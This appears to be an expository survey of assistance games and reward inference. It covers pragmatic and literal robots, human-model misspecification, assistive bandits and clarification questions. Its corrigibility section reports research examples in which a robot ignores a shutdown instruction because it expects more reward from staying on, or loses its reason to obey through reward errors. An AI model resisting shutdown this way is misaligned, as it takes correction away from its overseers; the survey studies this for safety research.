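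The running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions open to the person times the number open to the robot. With ten goals and ten actions for each player, that is about 1,000 combinations, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' coordinator would have 100 billion options at every step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say the method takes about as much computation as planning for a robot that already knows the goal.

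They tested the procedure on the block game by computing both robots' beliefs for a range of starting beliefs and values of β. As β grew, the literal robot's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's approached 1. The test confirms the algebra, but it involved two goals, two actions and no human participants. It can't show whether people would find the code obvious, or whether they would think to put a block on top because a literal robot might otherwise slip.

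### How often the conditions hold

The cut-down kitchen meets the conditions. The person has a choice only when she wants salad, in which case she can wait or add the spinach. If she reasons about a literal robot with β_R = 1, adding the spinach gives her a 73% chance of salad and waiting gives her 58%, so she adds it. Waiting then indicates that she wants soup, and adding spinach indicates that she wants salad. A robot that knows the recipe can finish the right meal after either action, so signalling her goal this way loses no reward.

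In both games, one of the goals leaves the person a choice between equally good actions, so she can use that choice to signal to the robot without giving anything up. Many ordinary tasks leave a similar choice, such as the order in which someone puts ingredients on a counter.

The paperclip game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives the person less room to convey θ without losing reward. In a version where θ can only be 0.1, 0.49 or 0.9, after one round of reasoning the person makes two staples if θ is 0.1, one staple and one paperclip if it is 0.49, and two paperclips if it is 0.9. Each value leads to a different action, so the first condition holds. But when θ is 0.49, she and the robot end up with 51 of each, worth 51. If the robot had known θ from the start, she would have made two staples and it would have made 50 of each, for a total of 51.02.

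The game therefore fails the second condition by 0.02, or about 0.04% of the reward. Comparing the alternatives shows that the three signals are still the best the pair can do. So the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for one round to be enough, and a designer who discarded the strategies whenever the procedure reported failure would sometimes discard the best ones.

The original paperclip game, in which θ can be any number between 0 and 1, also fails the first condition, because with three actions and infinitely many goals, some action must belong to more than one goal. Yet the robot doesn't need to distinguish θ = 0.1 from θ = 0.2, because it should make 90 staples either way. Counting goals as the same when they call for the same behaviour from both players would make the first condition easier to meet, but signalling could still lower the reward.

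The method can't work in large tasks, because there are far more possible goals than actions. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft in which a person wants to build a particular house and the assistant isn't told which one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and about 20,000 actions, most of them unavailable at any given moment, so one action can't identify the house. Even if all 20,000 were always available and each sequence of actions stood for a different house, the person would need a sequence of more than 90 actions.

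But the assistant can do something useful before she has specified the whole house. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that digging a foundation requires very little knowledge of the goal, while adding the final decorations requires a lot. A useful theory for such tasks would have to cover actions that narrow down the possible goals without settling on one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this split leverage and leave it to future work, along with a version of their procedure that spreads the signal over several steps.

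### What "corrigible" means here

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the pragmatic robot corrigible because the person can convey any goal to it and achieve that goal, whatever the robot believed at first. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), the undergraduate thesis that preceded the paper, defines the word as "responsive to correction". By this standard the literal robot is incorrigible when b is below 1/3, since nothing the person does will get her shape A.

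The word "corrigibility" usually covers much more. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, required a corrigible system to tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must also not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates out the part about obeying requests to shut down and not trying to prevent them.

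A person can successfully tell a robot what she wants, and the robot may still refuse to shut down. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives an example in which a robot has 100 rounds to help a person and two possible actions. One would lose her 1 point and the other would gain her 1, but the robot doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad one, and she tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that the action is bad. But with 99 rounds left, it expects to gain her more by staying on and proposing the other action, so it ignores the instruction. In this example, the problem goes away if she can also tell it to wait.

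Non-obstruction is a closer match. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) calls a system non-obstructive if it would still serve the person at least as well as one that had shut down, even if her goals changed and her behaviour changed with them. The block game has no off switch, but we can similarly compare her score with and without the robot. Suppose she wants A, but the robot thinks A unlikely, with b = 0.2. She puts her block on the side and earns 1 point. The literal robot then puts its block on top and brings the total back to 0, so she would have been better off without it. The pragmatic robot brings the total to 2.

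Carey and Everitt also warn that robots in assistance games may ignore instructions if their prior is inaccurate. In an earlier paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gave examples in which errors in the programmed reward function remove a robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. He argued for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module is correct.

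The block game is robust to one of these errors, a badly mistaken prior. For any b strictly between 0 and 1, a block on the side comes to mean A and a block on top comes to mean B, so a rational person can correct the robot with a single block. But if the robot gives her goal a probability of 0, or if its designers left that goal off the list, Bayes' rule can never give it a positive probability. Suppose she wants both blocks on top, a shape missing from the robot's list. She puts her block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants B, and it puts its own block on the side.

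## What happens when the robot misjudges whether it is being taught

A pragmatic robot infers too much from a person who isn't trying to teach it, and may then build the wrong shape in the block game. A literal robot learns too little from someone who is teaching, and since a robot often won't know whether a person is trying to teach it, Milli and Dragan asked which assumption is safer.

### A ranking of the four pairs

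Write H_lit and H_ped for the literal and the pedagogic human, R_lit and R_prag for the literal and the pragmatic robot, and U(H, R) for the average payoff that a person and a robot get together. Milli and Dragan proved that

U(H_ped, R_prag) ≥ U(H_ped, R_lit) ≥ U(H_lit, R_lit) ≥ U(H_lit, R_prag).

Each inequality takes one line:

- U(H_ped, R_prag) ≥ U(H_ped, R_lit), because R_prag is the best response to H_ped.
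- U(H_ped, R_lit) ≥ U(H_lit, R_lit), because H_ped does at least as well with R_lit as H_lit does.
- U(H_lit, R_lit) ≥ U(H_lit, R_prag), because R_lit is the best response to H_lit.

The proof requires the person and the robot to share the payoff, which can be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's guess about θ. Each robot must also respond as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. The person, however, can be irrational in any way, provided that her teaching works at least as well on a literal robot as simply pursuing her goal would.

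That condition fails for the person in the paperclip game who signalled too much. She earned less on average than an expert, which violates the second inequality.

The park gives a case in which all four payoffs differ. Suppose the robot runs its errand after watching one walk, and asking the person about the grass costs her 0.8. After a walk on the pavement, the literal robot's belief that grass is acceptable is 1/3. Asking is then worth 1/3 × 3 − 0.8 = 0.2, so it asks. The pragmatic robot's belief is 1/5, if it expects a teacher who picks the grass three times in four. Asking would be worth −0.2, so it keeps to the pavement. These are the average rewards from the errand:

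| Person | Robot | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 1.125 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1.000 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.900 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.750 |

The literal robot infers too little when a teacher walks on the pavement, so it sometimes asks an unnecessary question. If a literal human just happens to take the pavement, the pragmatic robot reads too much into her choice, becomes fairly sure that grass is forbidden, and never finds out otherwise.

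An inference that is too strong tends to do more harm than one that is too weak, because a robot that is still unsure can ask or keep watching, while an overconfident one has no reason to. The teacher in the proof also chose her actions to work on a literal robot, so that robot benefits from her teaching even though it doesn't know she is teaching.

Under this ranking, the literal robot has the better worst case. It gets at least U(H_lit, R_lit) whichever kind of person it works with, and the pragmatic robot can't guarantee more than that. But a designer may care about the average over many users instead. In the park, the pragmatic robot does better on average when more than about 55% of people teach.

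### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on the paths from the tile experiment, in which one group of people only crossed a grid and another also had to show an observer which colours were safe. Each robot initially treated all eight reward functions as equally likely, then watched a path and chose the most probable function. The pragmatic robot expected people to follow Ho and colleagues' step-by-step teaching model, with the settings that had best reproduced people's paths.

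As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with the people who were teaching, but that difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that teachers are better off with a literal robot. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot was right almost every time and clearly beat the literal robot, so we need to explain why it lost that advantage with human teachers.

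For example, suppose orange is safe, but a teacher forgets to show this and walks past an orange tile. A literal robot with β = 1 expects people to skip a safe orange tile half the time and a dangerous one 88% of the time, so its belief that orange is safe falls from 50% to 36%. If the robot instead expected a teacher to step on a safe colour 95% of the time and never on a dangerous one, its belief would fall to about 5%.

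Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people asked to teach were acting literally. When they checked which model fitted each person better, it was the literal model for 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach. In a simulation where 70% of teachers followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

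They also tried a model in which each person switches between the two styles, choosing each action by the pedagogic model with probability α. A single α of 0.5 fitted the whole group best, but even 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model, probably because each pure model gives almost zero probability to a few of the moves people made. When every simulated teacher had α = 0.5, the pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time. When α was fitted to each person separately, its accuracy fell back to 90%, because α varied a lot between people.

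Mixing the two styles accounts for about ten points of lost accuracy. That doesn't fully explain why the pragmatic robot did worse than the literal one, because at 90% accuracy it would still have done better. People must also have departed from the teaching model in ways that neither mixture captures. Milli and Dragan regard these unknown departures as the best reason to prefer a literal robot. But the evidence comes from a single small task, and a better model of teaching might restore some of the pragmatic robot's advantage.

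### When better predictions lead to worse inferences

A more accurate human model does not necessarily help the pragmatic robot infer rewards. When Milli and Dragan gave it the step-by-step mixture, which predicted the teachers' behaviour much better, it inferred their rewards no better than before. They then showed that a model that predicts behaviour better can lead the robot to infer rewards less accurately.

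Their example is abstract, but it works equally well in a kitchen. A person who wants soup either gets out bowls or waits. If she wants salad, she either gets out plates or waits. The robot has records of nine meals, and two models of how she behaves:

| | Bowls | Waits | Plates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meals when she wanted soup | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Meals when she wanted salad | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, if she wants soup | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
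| Model 1, if she wants salad | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, if she wants salad | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the records exactly. It gives them a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, four times as high as model 2's (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵.

Now let the robot infer the meal from what she does, starting from equal probabilities for soup and salad. Bowls always mean soup and plates always mean salad under both models, so only the three meals at which she waited matter. Model 1 gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 each time, or 1/8 for all three together. Model 2 takes waiting as a sign of salad, with a probability of 2/3. It is right about two of the meals and wrong about one, which gives 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 0.148. That beats 0.125. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3 here, which would reverse the result.)

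The example depends on a mistaken prior. She wanted salad at six of the nine meals, but the robot initially considered soup and salad equally likely. Model 2 overestimates how often she waits when she wants salad, which happens to offset the error in the prior. With the correct prior of 1/3 for soup, model 1 would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 only 16/125 (0.128).

On average, no model infers reward better than a perfect human model with a correct prior. But real robots have neither, and an imperfect model can become better at predicting behaviour by capturing details that have nothing to do with reward. For example, a model that correctly predicts which hand a person uses will fit her behaviour better, but the robot will learn nothing more about what she wants for dinner. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting the model to maximise the accuracy of its reward inferences instead, though this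 is harder to compute because each inference involves every possible reward function.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a slight error in the robot's model of a person can, in the worst case, cause an unlimited error in the reward it infers. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the robot expects but whose reward parameters are very far from the robot's estimate. Her behaviour differs from the robot's model at precisely the actions the robot happened to see, which is unlikely to occur by accident.

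Their more hopeful result requires both the real person's behaviour and the robot's model of it to be strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as some reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as the reward rises further. Under this condition,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model.

The number c measures how strongly log-concave the two are. The model's error is the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, averaged over the states she visits. Halving the model's error therefore halves the limit on the error in θ. The error in θ could still rise while staying below the limit, so this doesn't contradict the kitchen example. Hong and colleagues checked the result in grid worlds and a lunar landing game, partly with data from real people, and found that small errors in the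 model did not cause large errors in the reward.

Ordinary teaching can satisfy the condition. In the paperclip game, the person's choice changes from two staples to one of each, then to two paperclips, as θ rises, and never changes back. Someone who spelled out θ in binary would violate the condition, because the last digit keeps switching between 0 and 1 as θ rises.

Literal robots also do worse when their model of the human is wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots given a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with robots that always assumed Boltzmann-rational behaviour. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person heads for a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one, and the Boltzmann robot concludes that she values the two about equally. *Partial Identifiability and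 Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard human models as wrong in most applications, but notes experimental evidence that making them more accurate reduces the harm.

### What it costs when nobody teaches

The kitchen simulations in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* make it possible to separate the cost of misjudging a person from the cost of her not teaching. Malik and colleagues used three ingredients and four recipes. They varied whether the person taught, whether she made mistakes, and what the robot expected on both counts. These are the percentages of meals that came out right:

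| Person | Pragmatic robot, expects no mistakes | Pragmatic robot, expects mistakes | Literal robot, expects no mistakes | Literal robot, expects mistakes | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaches, no mistakes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 94 |
| Teaches, makes mistakes | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 | 91 |
| Doesn't teach, no mistakes | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 | 70 |
| Doesn't teach, makes mistakes | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 | 41 |

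Malik and colleagues emphasise the averages in the last column. The person and robot succeeded more than 90% of the time when the person taught, about 70% when she didn't teach but was rational, and about 40% when she didn't teach and made mistakes. Two of the four robots in each average are literal, so these figures mainly show how much the person's teaching helps.

Comparing robots within a row shows the effect of misjudging the person. When she doesn't teach and makes mistakes, the literal robot that expects exactly this gets 48% of meals right, while the pragmatic robots get 36% and 41%, which is 7 to 12 points lower. If she had taught, the robot with the right model of her would have got 97% right. So in this case, whether she teaches affects success several times as much as whether the robot judges this correctly.

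Small differences in the table may be chance. For example, with a rational person who doesn't teach, one pragmatic robot scored 74% and the literal robot with the right model scored 70%. The third line of the proof shows that the pragmatic robot can't have a real advantage here if the literal robot is responding as well as it can.

The literal robot that expects mistakes did surprisingly badly with teachers, at 75%, probably because of how these teachers signal. In some of the kitchens, a person who wants a sandwich waits on purpose, and this robot may well treat the waiting as a mistake. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that is consistent with this explanation. Even with unlimited data, a robot that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour is sure to learn the right policies only from people who take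 the best action more often than any other. The teacher in Milli and Dragan's ranking avoids this problem because she adapts her teaching to the literal robot, whereas these teachers had adapted theirs to a pragmatic one.

In a follow-up, Malik and colleagues tried ten patterns of human behaviour, including a bias towards waiting. As before, teaching led to more correct meals and made the pair less sensitive to the person's mistakes.

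### Average reward and control over the outcome

In a 2026 reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, whether or not its model of her is accurate. This gives her more control over the outcome and makes the robot less likely to stick overconfidently to its first guess. They support the argument with the block game and have not tested it with people.

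The block game is small enough to check both sides. Suppose people want A 20% of the time and the robot knows this. The pairs earn these totals:

| Person | Robot | If she wants A | If she wants B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

Milli and Dragan's ranking holds. With a person who isn't teaching, the literal robot averages 1.6 and the pragmatic robot 1.2. But the literal robot gets its average by building B for everyone, so a person who wants A gets nothing. With the pragmatic robot, she gets A even if she has never thought about teaching.

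Both results can be true because they measure different things. An average gives little weight to a goal that few people have, whereas control is about whether a person can get what she wants at all, however unusual it is. On that measure the pragmatic robot is clearly better in this game. But it also responds to actions that she didn't intend as signals, so a person who wants B and doesn't know the code will get A half the time. She can prevent this by putting her block on top, but only if she knows or discovers that she should.

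The averages also depend on the robot having the right prior. Suppose the robot believes that 20% of people want A, but half of them do. With people who don't teach, the literal robot would average 1.0 and the pragmatic robot 1.5. In this game, if more than a third of people want the shape the robot considers unlikely, the pragmatic robot does better even when nobody teaches. Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't cover this case, because a robot with the wrong prior isn't giving its best response.

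The ranking also doesn't show which mistake is worse with a given person. If people want A 30% of the time and the robot knows it, interpreting a teacher literally loses 0.6 on average, while interpreting a literal human as a teacher loses only 0.1. The pragmatic robot is then the better choice on average if more than one person in seven teaches. That threshold rises to half of people when 20% want A, and to 78% when 10% want A. A designer would need to know roughly how many users teach, how common each goal is, and how bad it is for someone with a rare goal to get the wrong result.

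### Estimating how a person teaches

A robot doesn't have to commit itself to one assumption. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, had the robot keep a joint belief about the reward parameter θ and the person's teaching strategy φ:

b_new(θ, φ) ∝ P(a | s, θ, φ) · b(θ, φ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot rescales the results to add up to 1.

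In the block game with b = 0.2, suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the person is teaching. After she puts her block on the side, its belief that she wants A is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 1/2, which lies between the literal robot's 1/3 and the pragmatic robot's 1. If the robot later learns that she wanted B, it can conclude that she wasn't teaching. If she had put her block on top and the robot then learned that she wanted B, its odds that she was teaching would double.

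Losey and O'Malley simulated a person who teaches a robot to separate short screws from long ones by pointing to one short screw each time. She might point to any short screw at random, or to the longest one that still counts as short. If she points to a 3 cm screw, a random choice shows only that the cutoff is above 3 cm, while a deliberate one shows that it is just above 3 cm. The robot can't tell from one screw how she is choosing. But if she keeps pointing to screws of about 3 cm, she is probably choosing deliberately.

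Over repeated rounds with 100,000 simulated users, the robot that learned each person's strategy made fewer sorting errors than robots that always assumed one strategy or kept a fixed mixture of the two. This held when 90% of users chose deliberately but the robot started with equal probabilities for the two strategies. In that case, the robot with the fixed mixture did worse than the one that always assumed deliberate choice.

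A second simulation used demonstrations on a grid, where people's strategies ranged from favouring low-reward squares (φ = −1) to favouring high-reward ones (φ = +1). A robot that estimated φ lost less reward than one that assumed either extreme, even when some of the person's actions were random in a way the robot hadn't allowed for. However, Losey and O'Malley didn't compare this robot with the ordinary literal one, which assumes φ = 0. Their method also assumes each person's strategy stays the same, though they suggest the robot could gradually forget old evidence if the strategy changes.

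*Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (2018) reports results from both simulations and real users. In the simulations, its results followed the same order as Milli and Dragan's ranking, with a marked loss when the learner expected a teacher and the user wasn't one. A learner that allowed for both kinds of user did about as well as one with the correct assumption. Human participants also earned consistently more with this learner than with one that assumed they weren't teaching. On the tile paths, however, allowing for both brought no improvement. That robot allowed for literal behaviour and one idealised style of teaching, and may have missed the styles that people used.

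To adapt to a person, the robot must also act on what it has learned about her. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, using language models that built block structures from two speakers' instructions. Both speakers sometimes left out a colour or a number. The model could always fill Pia's gaps from context, but the obvious guess was right for only 4 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions.

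A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question cost 5. Asking therefore pays whenever the best guess is less than 75% likely to be right. A builder that understood the two speakers would ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction and never ask Pia anything. The models asked this many questions on average:

| Model | To Pia | To Lisa | Correct structures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
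| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

In a separate experiment, the models rated their confidence after each structure instead of asking questions. GPT-5.1 was less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's, by 0.6 points on a four-point scale, but it hardly ever asked questions when it could. Gemini asked roughly as many questions as there were incomplete instructions, whoever was speaking, which wasted almost 60 points with Pia. Half of the human participants typed at least one question, although nobody answered, and this half did distinguish between the speakers, asking on 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may adapt better.

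Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples for which the true reward is known, so they don't have to specify a human model. This is close to Milli and Dragan's suggestion of optimising for inference instead of prediction. The examples can include mistakes, gestures and deliberate teaching, and nobody has to label which is which. With enough data, the network's inferences approach the best possible from that kind of behaviour. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

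The known rewards are essential because behaviour alone can't, in general, reveal both what a person wants and how she acts on it. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof of this by Armstrong and Mindermann. A person who always avoids the grass might dislike it and be rational, or love it and always do the opposite of what she wants. Losey and O'Malley's robot can estimate both only because its designers limited the range of strategies it considers.

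Experiments can supply such data by telling people what to want, as the tile experiment did. But the method works only if the people a robot later meets behave like the people in its training data. A person's behavior will gradually diverge from that data if she changes her demonstrations as she gets to know the robot, or if she is still finding out what she likes.

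## When the person is still learning her own preferences

In all the models so far, the person knows θ and the robot has to learn it. But people often discover what they like by trying things, and a robot that watches them will see many choices they wouldn't repeat. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot could help someone who is still learning what she likes.

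A multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is a problem in which someone chooses repeatedly among options without knowing their average rewards. She has to divide her choices between exploring, which tells her more about the options, and exploiting the one that looks best. In the assistive version, a robot stands between the person and the options. Suppose it makes her a drink each morning, which is worth 1 if she enjoys it and 0 if she doesn't. Each round has three steps:

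1. She suggests a drink, based on what she has had before and whether she enjoyed it.
2. The robot sees her suggestion and chooses a drink, which may be a different one.
3. She finds out whether she enjoys it. The robot doesn't.

Each drink i has a fixed average reward μ_i, which neither the person nor the robot knows at the start. Together they try to minimise regret, the sum over all rounds of μ* − μ_i, where μ* is the average reward of the best drink and i is the drink the robot served in that round.

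In the original assistance game, the person has all her private information from the beginning. Here she acquires it gradually, learning about a drink only when the robot gives it to her, so the robot controls what she can learn as well as what she gets. The robot can always do as well as she would alone by serving whatever she suggests. To do better, it has to make good use of rewards that only she can see.

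### Copying her most frequent choice

Helping is easy if she already knows what she likes and only makes occasional mistakes. The robot can serve whichever drink she has suggested most often. If she suggests the best drink with frequency f* and each other drink i with a lower frequency f_i, Chan and colleagues show that the total expected regret is at most

[sum over the other drinks i of (μ* − μ_i) / (√f* − √f_i)²].

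Suppose she enjoys her favourite drink on 80% of mornings and each of three others on 50%. If she suggests the favourite 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the limit on regret is about 3.3, however many years the robot works for her. In an ordinary bandit problem, regret has no such limit and grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, because a learner can never quite stop checking the alternatives.

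The same copying rule can fail badly when the person is still learning. Suppose she knows that she enjoys coffee half the time, and has never tried tea, which she would enjoy 80% of the time. On the first morning she asks for tea and doesn't enjoy it, which happens one time in five. Her average for tea is now 0, so the next day she asks for coffee. If the robot breaks ties in favour of her latest suggestion, it serves coffee. If she always suggests the drink with the best average so far, neither of them will ever choose tea again, and she loses 0.3 in expected reward every morning. Chan and colleagues prove that a greedy learner and a copying robot can get stuck this way.

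She might have got stuck on coffee without the robot too, but the robot can also stop a person from discovering a preference she would have discovered alone. Suppose she picks between the two drinks at random one morning in ten. Alone, she would have tea about once every 20 mornings, and those cups would eventually change her mind. With the copying robot, her requests for tea are very unlikely ever to outnumber her requests for coffee, so the robot overrules them and she never finds out that she likes tea.

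A robot that knows she is learning can avoid this by sometimes serving each drink regardless of what she suggests. For example, it could serve tea on mornings 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on. She then keeps trying every drink, so her average for each approaches the true one. As long as she suggests the drink with the highest average so far more often than any other, her most frequent suggestion will eventually be the best drink. Because the forced trials become rarer, the average regret per morning approaches zero. Chan and colleagues call a human-robot pair consistent if it achieves this.

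### Learning from win-stay-lose-shift

Consistency doesn't limit how long the pair takes. To do as well as the best possible learner, the robot needs more detailed information about her rewards. She can provide it with a surprisingly crude strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, in which she suggests the drink she just had if she enjoyed it and otherwise suggests one of the others at random.

She would do rather badly with this strategy on her own. If she had only tea and coffee to choose from, she would switch to coffee after 20% of her cups of tea and back to tea after 50% of her cups of coffee, so in the long run she would drink coffee on 2/7 of mornings. This lowers her average reward by about 0.086 per morning, and the loss never shrinks because she forgets everything except the last cup.

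But her suggestion tells the robot exactly how she liked that cup. Here is a week with four drinks:

| Morning | She suggests | What the robot infers | The robot serves | Does she enjoy it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Coffee | Nothing yet | Coffee | No |
| 2 | Tea | The coffee was bad | Tea | Yes |
| 3 | Tea | The tea was good | Tea | Yes |
| 4 | Tea | The tea was good | Tea | No |
| 5 | Juice | The tea was bad | Tea | Yes |
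| 6 | Tea | The tea was good | Cocoa | No |
| 7 | Coffee | The cocoa was bad | Tea | Yes |

On morning 5 she would have given up tea after one bad cup, but the robot has recorded that two of the three cups were good, so it serves tea again. On morning 6 it tries cocoa, which she hasn't asked for. On morning 7 she suggests coffee, which she disliked the only time she had it. The robot treats her suggestion only as information about how much she liked the cocoa.

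Each morning, the robot knows every reward the person has experienced so far, which is the same information a learner acting alone would have. It can therefore follow the best possible strategy for an ordinary bandit, and the pair's regret will be as low as that strategy's.

A robot may learn less about each cup from a careful learner's suggestions. If she has enjoyed tea 20 times out of 25, she will probably suggest it again whether or not she enjoyed the last cup. So a person who is better at learning alone doesn't necessarily do better with a robot.

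She doesn't have to intend her suggestions as signals, but the robot has to know that she is using win-stay-lose-shift. Her suggestions reveal the reward exactly only because there are two possible rewards. Chan and colleagues point out that she could also suggest one fixed drink after every good cup and another after every bad one, which would tell the robot just as much if it knew what each drink meant.

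### How much her suggestions must convey

Chan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every strategy. Suppose that any of N options is equally likely to be the best, and that the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most f in a given round. Then her suggestions up to that round must carry at least

(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With four options, it takes 2 bits to identify the best one, so a robot that is wrong 10% of the time needs at least 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits.

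The proof uses Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains after seeing the evidence. The simple formula is loose because it subtracts a whole bit for the uncertainty about whether the robot's guess is right. When the guess is right 90% of the time, that uncertainty is only 0.47 bits. The full inequality raises the minimum in this example to about 1.37 bits. With two options, the simple formula is never above zero, so it gives no useful minimum.

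Her suggestions can't convey more than she has learned, so the same minimum applies to the information that passes from her experiences to her suggestions. So a robot that always serves its current best guess may fail because it never gives her the experiences she needs to correct it.

### Which mistakes about a learner are tolerable

To see how much help is possible in practice, Chan and colleagues simulated four options over 50 rounds, with each option's chance of success drawn at random between 0 and 1. The best of four such options succeeds 80% of the time on average, so always choosing it would earn about 40. The robot was a neural network that they trained by trial and error, with one simulated type of person at a time. Besides win-stay-lose-shift, there were four kinds of learner:

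- **ε-greedy** picks the option with the best average so far, but sometimes picks at random.
- **Thompson sampling** picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given her experience.
- **Upper credible limit (UCL)** favours options that could turn out to be very good, with some added noise. Researchers have used it as a model of how people behave in bandit problems.
- **The Gittins index** plans ahead and is close to the best possible.

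Over 100,000 runs, win-stay-lose-shift with a well-matched robot had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the Gittins index, the best learner without help. The theorem implies that the pair could have matched the Gittins index, and Chan and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect training of the robot.

Across 12 variants of these strategies, regret with the robot's help tended to be lower when the person's first five choices revealed more about the best option (correlation −0.82). People who used less random strategies were generally easier to help.

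A robot won't usually know how someone learns, so Chan and colleagues tested each trained robot with every type of person. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help, to one decimal place. The last row and column are for someone who knows which option is best and occasionally picks at random:

| Actual person | Robot expects ε-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson | UCL | Gittins | Knows her mind |
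| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε-greedy | 2.1 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −0.1 | −4.0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| Thompson | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| UCL | 1.8 | −1.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Gittins | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Knows her mind | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −3.1 | 1.5 |

When the robot assumed that the person already knew her preferences, its help was worse than no help for four of the five learners. The safest assumption was that she was an ε-greedy learner, which helped everyone except the Gittins learner, who needed little help. Assuming Thompson sampling or UCL was also tolerable unless the person was actually ε-greedy. Assuming a nearly perfect learner was a poor choice because it helped only the UCL learner. A designer who doesn't know how people learn should therefore probably not assume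 that they learn well.

The robot also infers rewards less accurately when it mistakes a learner for someone who already knows her preferences. For three of the five learners, a robot that made this mistake gave the true rewards a lower probability density after watching five choices than before watching any, so it would have had a better estimate if it had ignored her choices.

### When her own choices are carried out

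In the drinks example, the person loses nothing by suggesting juice, because the robot can serve tea anyway. Chan and colleagues also tried two arrangements in which the person sometimes acts for herself. In one, she and the robot take turns. In the other, the robot decides each round whether to choose or let her choose, and it sees her choice only if it lets her choose.

The person then has to give up reward to send a signal. If tea succeeds 80% of the time and everything else 50%, she loses 0.3 in reward on average each time she switches away from tea to report a bad cup. Win-stay-lose-shift was therefore less attractive in these versions, although adding a robot still reduced the strategy's regret. As before, a robot that ignored the fact that she was learning was almost always worse than no robot.

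When the robot had to decide whether it or the person would choose, it learned to help in three phases. It first tried the options itself so that she could see what each was like. Then it let her choose for a while and watched. For the remaining rounds, it chose the option she seemed to prefer. A robot trained with someone who already knew her preferences skipped the first phase because it had nothing to show her.

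In the model, the options never change and their rewards don't depend on the situation, whereas a real person might like coffee only before noon. Chan and colleagues used simple algorithms as the learners and tested no human participants. Their robots also needed a simulation of the person to train with.

### Risk-averse learners and real ones

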